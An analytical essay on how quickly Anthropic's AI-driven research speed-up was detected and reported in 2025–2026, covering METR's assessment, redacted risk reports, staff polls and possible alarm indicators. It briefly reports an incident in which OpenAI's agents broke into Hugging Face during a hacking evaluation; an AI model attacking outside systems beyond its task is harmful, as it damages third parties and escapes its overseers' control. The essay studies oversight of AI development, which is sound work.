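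It may be possible to check the evidence without publishing it. A second team of evaluators could read the full report and say whether they agree, or a government agency could ask for it in confidence. thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026, one involving a stolen access key for public models, though it believes the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information. A second confidential reader still seems worth the risk, especially one who starts at the same time as the first and so adds no delay.

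Reviewers can at least be explicit about what is missing. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the public text with the original and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. In the acceleration report, METR could disclose what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether a finding depended on that material, so that readers know which conclusions rest only on METR's word.

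### Why an incident gets a faster response

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows how long a developer can take to respond even when something has clearly gone wrong. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage, including Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

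| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | 38 |
| August 26 | METR publishes an outside investigation | 46 |

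OpenAI started containing the agents on the day it identified them but didn't announce the pause until 29 days later, though the pause may have begun earlier. It covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release.

If a pause in response to a trend also took 29 days, the graded plan in the previous section would fail in its fastest case. The developer in that case has about 53 days between 2x and 3x, but would need 57 for the reading, the analysis and the pause.

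A response to a trend would probably take longer than that. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it and said so publicly before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers, but there is no victim to come forward when research speeds up. OpenAI could also establish from its records what the agents had done, whereas an estimate of the speed multiplier has a wide range, and a manager who wants to wait can always point to the lower end.

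An incident also suggests a remedy, which is to stop the agents involved and fix the weakness they exploited. A faster pace of research is harder to respond to, because it comes from thousands of useful pieces of work, none of them obviously wrong, and the people who would have to stop it are often proud of it.

Developers face deadlines for reporting safety incidents, but none of these deadlines starts when AI doubles the speed of AI research. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York will give them 72 hours, and the EU code sets deadlines from two to 15 days depending on the harm.

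A developer could remove part of this difference by treating a reading above the alarm level as an incident. It would open a case the same day, make one named executive responsible for it, and tell the board and the embedded evaluators within a fixed number of days. The executive could still decide that the reading was a false alarm, but would have to sign a written explanation. Regulators could require a report on the same terms, and 15 days is an obvious starting point for the deadline because California already uses it for incidents.

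## Checking the procedure against Anthropic's record, 2025–2026

Anthropic had no such rule when its progress sped up. METR dates the speed-up to around October 2025 and published its findings on November 5, 2026, about 13 months later. In between, Anthropic issued two risk reports and several system cards. These documents make it possible to work out roughly how long each step took and whether another indicator would have given an earlier warning.

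### Thirteen months of reports

| Date | Event | Conclusion about R&D acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The speed-up begins, by METR's later dating | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's first Risk Report | Very low risk of catastrophe from automated research |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Pace up 1.86x or 4.28x, depending on the assumed start |
| May | METR reviews the February report | The report doesn't adequately support its conclusion |
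| August 14 | Anthropic's second Risk Report, on models as of July 15 | Speed-up below 2x |
| September 22 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x |
| By November 5 | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7x |
| November 5 | METR's assessment, and its review of the August report | 1.9x on benchmarks, about 2x overall |
| November 10 | Anthropic's second amended stock market filing | Threshold met, on a forecast |

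The February report came out about four months after the speed-up began, but its section on automated research was mainly about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate R&D in any field. In its May review, METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR also faulted the staff survey that Anthropic relied on because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

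METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. It asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators. Anthropic was already collecting some evidence of this kind. METR noted in the updated version of its review that the non-public material for the review included results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

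The first public figure close to METR's later estimate came in April. Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. The AECI uses both internal and public benchmarks. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, growth in AECI scores had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth had risen by a factor of 4.28.

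An estimate almost identical to METR's 1.9x was public seven months before METR's report. It deserved little trust at the time because it was based on about three models, and moving the starting point by one model more than doubled the estimate. Mythos had scored 5.8 points above the old trend, but Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only 1 point above it.

### What METR found

METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The agreed scope of METR's roughly 15 interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data that it considered too sensitive.

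The estimates vary a good deal with the method:

| Method | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95 percent interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x wouldn't surprise it |

The 95 percent interval allows for noise in the scores under one set of analysis choices. The wider range comes from changing those choices, and its lower end implies almost no acceleration. A reader who saw only the interval would be too confident that the pace had risen by at least half.

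METR gave two possible explanations for the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make its progress since then look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case a comparison across companies is presumably the less reliable one. The choice matters because an alarm set at 1.5x would go off at 1.9x but not at 1.4x.

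METR's figure of about 2x is a judgement that draws on evidence the public can't see. Most of the METR staff on the project came to agree with it, but some disagreement remained. They had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, according to a German translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, thezvi reports. Sceptical researchers changed their minds after seeing the data, which is some evidence that the hidden part is persuasive, but outsiders would still need to read it to judge for themselves.

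If the pace is 2x and, as METR guesses, about 80 percent of the acceleration is due to AI, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8x. Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of a doubling, so METR's guess could be well off without changing whether that requirement is met.

### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 system card because it covers newer, unreleased models, including three that The Indian Express lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. The public learned of Model 2 on August 14, when Anthropic disclosed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

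Late models have a disproportionate effect on an estimate of a new trend. If analysts know the old trend and the date of the bend, each model's weight in the estimate is proportional to the square of the time since the bend. Suppose a developer releases models 2, 4, 6 and 8 months after the bend and also has three internal models at 9, 11 and 12 months. The released models have weights of 4, 16, 36 and 64, which total 120. The internal models have weights of 81, 121 and 144, which total 346, so they provide about three quarters of the evidence about the new slope.

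The rise from 1.7x to 1.9x is too small to show that the pace is still increasing. METR's interval contains both numbers, and a few high-scoring recent models could account for the difference.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls in October, they reported a 12x productivity gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

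Infobae reports that METR discounted the polls because staff put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. The polls also covered users of a particular model, who may do the kind of work where that model helps most.

Greenblatt's rule turns these two uplifts into multipliers of 2.7x and 3.9x. If both polls were right and everyone at Anthropic gained as much as the respondents, the pace of research would have risen by nearly half within a few months. METR saw some signs that growth rates had risen recently, but none of its published estimates comes close to 3.9x.

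The polls might still have been useful if Anthropic had designed them for the purpose. When Anthropic published a 4x estimate from its staff in April, Redwood Research asked what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Redwood also wanted Anthropic to give its own view, or that of named senior researchers, and to leave such surveys out of system cards if it didn't think they were informative.

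METR considered the staff interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. They were also consistent with quite different figures, so they added little to its assessment.

### The public and private August reports

By August, Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, but readers of the public Risk Report couldn't tell. On the day the report came out, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarized its public message as being that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

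METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

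The public wording described the central estimate accurately but the uncertainty poorly. If the estimate were 1.97x with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was above 2x would be 46 percent. Anthropic's belief that it had probably overestimated would lower that chance, but hardly by enough to make "not yet" a fair summary. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

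METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner points out that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they hadn't, so the August report may well have been right about the threshold. Still, a safety team planning for the next six months needed to know that its models were at the threshold, and the public version gave the impression that they were some way below it.

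Anthropic's tests of individual research tasks couldn't have corrected that impression. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) found that the best of these tests had become too easy for models. It also found that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before.

In its first stock market filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened, but didn't name the episode.

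### Where the thirteen months went

If the speed-up began on October 1, 2025, the wait until METR's report was 57 weeks. It can be divided roughly as follows:

| Main cause of delay | Period | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Too few new models | October 1 to April 7 | 27 |
| Noise in the trend | April 7 to July 15 | 14 |
| Reporting and review | July 15 to November 5 | 16 |

The boundaries are approximate. April 7 is the date of the first published fit that came close to METR's figure, and July 15 is the date of the models that Anthropic privately judged to be near 2x. Anthropic's analysts may have suspected a doubling well before July, or they may have reached their estimate only while writing the August report.

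Better statistics would have helped very little during the first 27 weeks, because most of the models that established the new trend didn't exist yet. Only an indicator of the research itself could have given an earlier answer. Over the next 14 weeks, Anthropic had its first high score, but Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend line, and two estimates of the speed-up differed by a factor of more than two. More models and more precise scores would have shortened this second period.

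The last 16 weeks had little to do with measurement inside Anthropic. METR began work 28 days after July 15, spent 78 days on the investigation, and published 7 days after finishing. Anthropic published its own report 30 days after July 15. If the public version had included the private sentence saying that the speedup plausibly exceeded 2x, everyone would have known this 12 weeks sooner. No other change would have saved so much time for so little work, because this one didn't require another model, interview or calculation.

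Missing data affected outsiders at every stage, so it doesn't have its own row in the table. They lacked the internal scores, the efficiency data and the private estimate, which put them behind Anthropic throughout. Anthropic had this data, although a company can have data without examining it. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report also disclosed an 11-month gap in a safety classifier that the company hadn't noticed earlier.

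The length of the wait depends on which result counts as detection:

| Result | Who knew | Time since October 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate just below 2x | Anthropic's analysts | At most 10.5 months |
| Company estimate of at least 1.5x | Public | Nearly 12 months |
| 95 percent interval with a lower end of 1.5x | Public | 13 months |
| 95 percent interval entirely above 2x | Nobody, on the published evidence | Not yet |

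At 1.9x, 13 months bring as much progress as about 25 months at the old rate. The 16 weeks of reporting and review alone bring as much as about seven months did.

The calculations in the trend section fit this record reasonably well. They showed that detecting a doubled pace would take 12 months, given two years of past models and no known date for the change. METR compared the year since October 2025 with a baseline of about 19 months, and its 1.9x estimate is roughly four standard errors above no change, based on the interval it reported. The match is partly luck, because the example used invented noise and fewer models than METR had.

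The same reasoning suggests when the AECI alone could have been enough to raise an alarm. With evenly spaced models, the result, measured in standard errors, grows in proportion to the time since the change raised to the power 1.5. If the result was four standard errors after 12 months, it was about two after 7.5 months, in mid-May, and three after about 10 months, in late July. These dates assume analysts knew when the change happened. They didn't, so a strict test would have raised an alarm later.

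### Did the speed-up really begin in October?

METR identified the October date in retrospect, so nobody could have started timing the delay then. Searching past scores for the clearest bend is also likely to exaggerate how sharp it was. If the bend came instead with Opus 4.6, released on February 5, the delay until METR's report falls from 13 months to nine.

But the date could also be too late, because model scores bend when better models arrive, which is after the research that produced them. In the eleven-month example, faster research takes six months to produce one evaluated model. If Anthropic had a similar lag, its research began to speed up around April 2025, and the public heard about it a year and a half later.

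The causes of the acceleration make it even harder to date. METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August report that such factors explained the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI was a key reason it continued. Rodriguez writes that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted.

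Thirteen months is therefore probably too long an estimate of the delay between AI starting to drive the acceleration and METR's report. If AI became the main cause in April 2026, the report came seven months later. Nobody outside Anthropic can date that change, because the relevant evidence is redacted. The earlier date, at the start of the 13 months, is still more useful for planning protections, because a developer whose progress has doubled has less time to prepare, whether or not AI caused the doubling.

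METR limits its conclusion about the acceleration to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Naam argues that benchmarks select for clearly defined tasks and so overstate progress on real ones. He couldn't test this on Anthropic because the company hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

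A constant bias towards checkable tasks would not produce a bend, since it would affect scores both before and after October 2025. The bias would need to have grown, perhaps because Anthropic began training its models much harder on such tasks. This is possible, and it would make the speed-up narrower than the index suggests. But METR also saw evidence that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that all of Anthropic's capabilities are improving twice as fast, but a weaker reason to doubt that anything changed.

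The baseline could also be wrong. METR noted that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up since then. Anthropic's fits put its earlier trend at 13.6 to 15.7 points a year, and Epoch AI puts the whole field at 14 or 15 on its own index. These similar rates don't suggest that Anthropic's growth was unusually slow, but the two indexes use different benchmarks, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other.

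The redactions weaken the estimate of AI's share and the search for bottlenecks the most. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders who saw it might not have agreed with METR. The figures for reporting delays are more reliable because they depend on published dates, and they would be the same if the true speed-up were 1.4x.

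### Which alarm could have sounded first

The earliest usable signal was probably the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged. Anthropic found that code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and rose more steeply in 2026. Together, Kwa's basic formula and Greenblatt's rule convert a code count into a rough speed multiplier by raising the count to the power 0.275. The last column applies Kwa's central correction of 1.83x for wordier AI code.

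| Quarter | Code per person, against 2021–2024 | Implied multiplier | Implied multiplier, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5x | 1.29x | 1.09x |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8x | 1.62x | 1.37x |
| April–June 2026 | 8x | 1.77x | 1.50x |

Without the correction, an alarm at 1.25x would have sounded in early January 2026 and one at 1.5x in early April. With it, each would have sounded one quarter later. Under the graded plan described earlier, Anthropic would have started building its missing protections and informed outside reviewers in April or July. It declared its threshold met on November 10, four to seven months after that. (It had already begun some of the work on its own schedule.)

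Neither version would have justified a pause, because a 2x multiplier requires about 12 times as much code under these formulas, and Anthropic hadn't reached that by June. To justify a pause, Anthropic would have needed its AECI scores and the private estimate from the August report.

This test favours the code count because Kwa published his method only in July 2026, so the alarm could have been set with hindsight to sound on time. METR also thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025. An alarm that sounded in January because staff were merging more AI-written code would therefore have correctly indicated a speed-up, but perhaps not its cause.

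OpenAI's record suggests a substantial risk of false alarms. Any alarm based on agent activity would have gone off at OpenAI by August, yet its models have improved only about 1.17 times as fast as the field's trend. The alarm may turn out to have been early rather than false, and two companies are far too few to calculate an error rate.

If the code count's false alarm rate were 60 percent, twice the rate in the earlier invented example, an alarm would raise the chance of a doubling from 20 percent to only 27 percent. That would still be more than enough to justify modest preparations, but far too low to justify a pause.

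An alarm based on staff surveys would have gone off at about the same time. An earlier survey of Anthropic's heaviest users had a median estimate of 2x, which Greenblatt's rule converts to a multiplier of 1.46x, just under an alarm threshold of 1.5x. The 4x estimate from spring 2026 converts to 2.1x. A company that trusted the survey would have paused its largest training runs that spring, based on evidence that METR and Redwood Research both had good reasons to distrust.

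The AECI could have raised an alarm on April 7, but only if Anthropic believed its index had little noise. Mythos scored 5.8 points above the old trend. With a noise of 3 points per model, as in the earlier examples, Page's running total would have reached 1.4, less than half the alarm threshold of 3. Opus 4.7 would then have lowered it to 1.3. With a noise of 1.5 points, Mythos alone would have raised the total to 3.4 and set off the alarm.

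If the smaller figure is assumed when the larger one is true, a test run on a new model every two months would give a false alarm about once every two years instead of once every 20. That rate might still be acceptable for a company that used the alarm to begin a productivity trial, because a standing trial could have produced a result within about four weeks, in early May. No such trial appears to have been running.

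Pretraining data might have been a better indicator than any of these. METR saw historical figures on training efficiency, but the public version doesn't show when they began to change.

### From the finding to a response

After METR published its assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought, based on the assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed its threshold. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress inside Anthropic and where the company stood against its policy. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold.

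The two statements are compatible because the card concerns one finished model, while the filing concerns expected progress. No released model had clearly met the definition, so Anthropic would still have been waiting if it had waited for one to do so. Its promised analysis would be most useful if it included the forecasts behind the filing.

On November 30, Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed training a new Claude model until January 2027 and would assign more than 100 employees to safety work. If this was a response to the threshold, it came 20 days after the filing and about 14 months after the date METR gives for the start of the speed-up.

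Amodei, who announced the delay in an essay, also proposed requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more powerful model to build the next generation. A developer working at twice the old pace makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in four to six months, though progress should slow if its researchers can't use the new model. METR's 78-day investigation would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.
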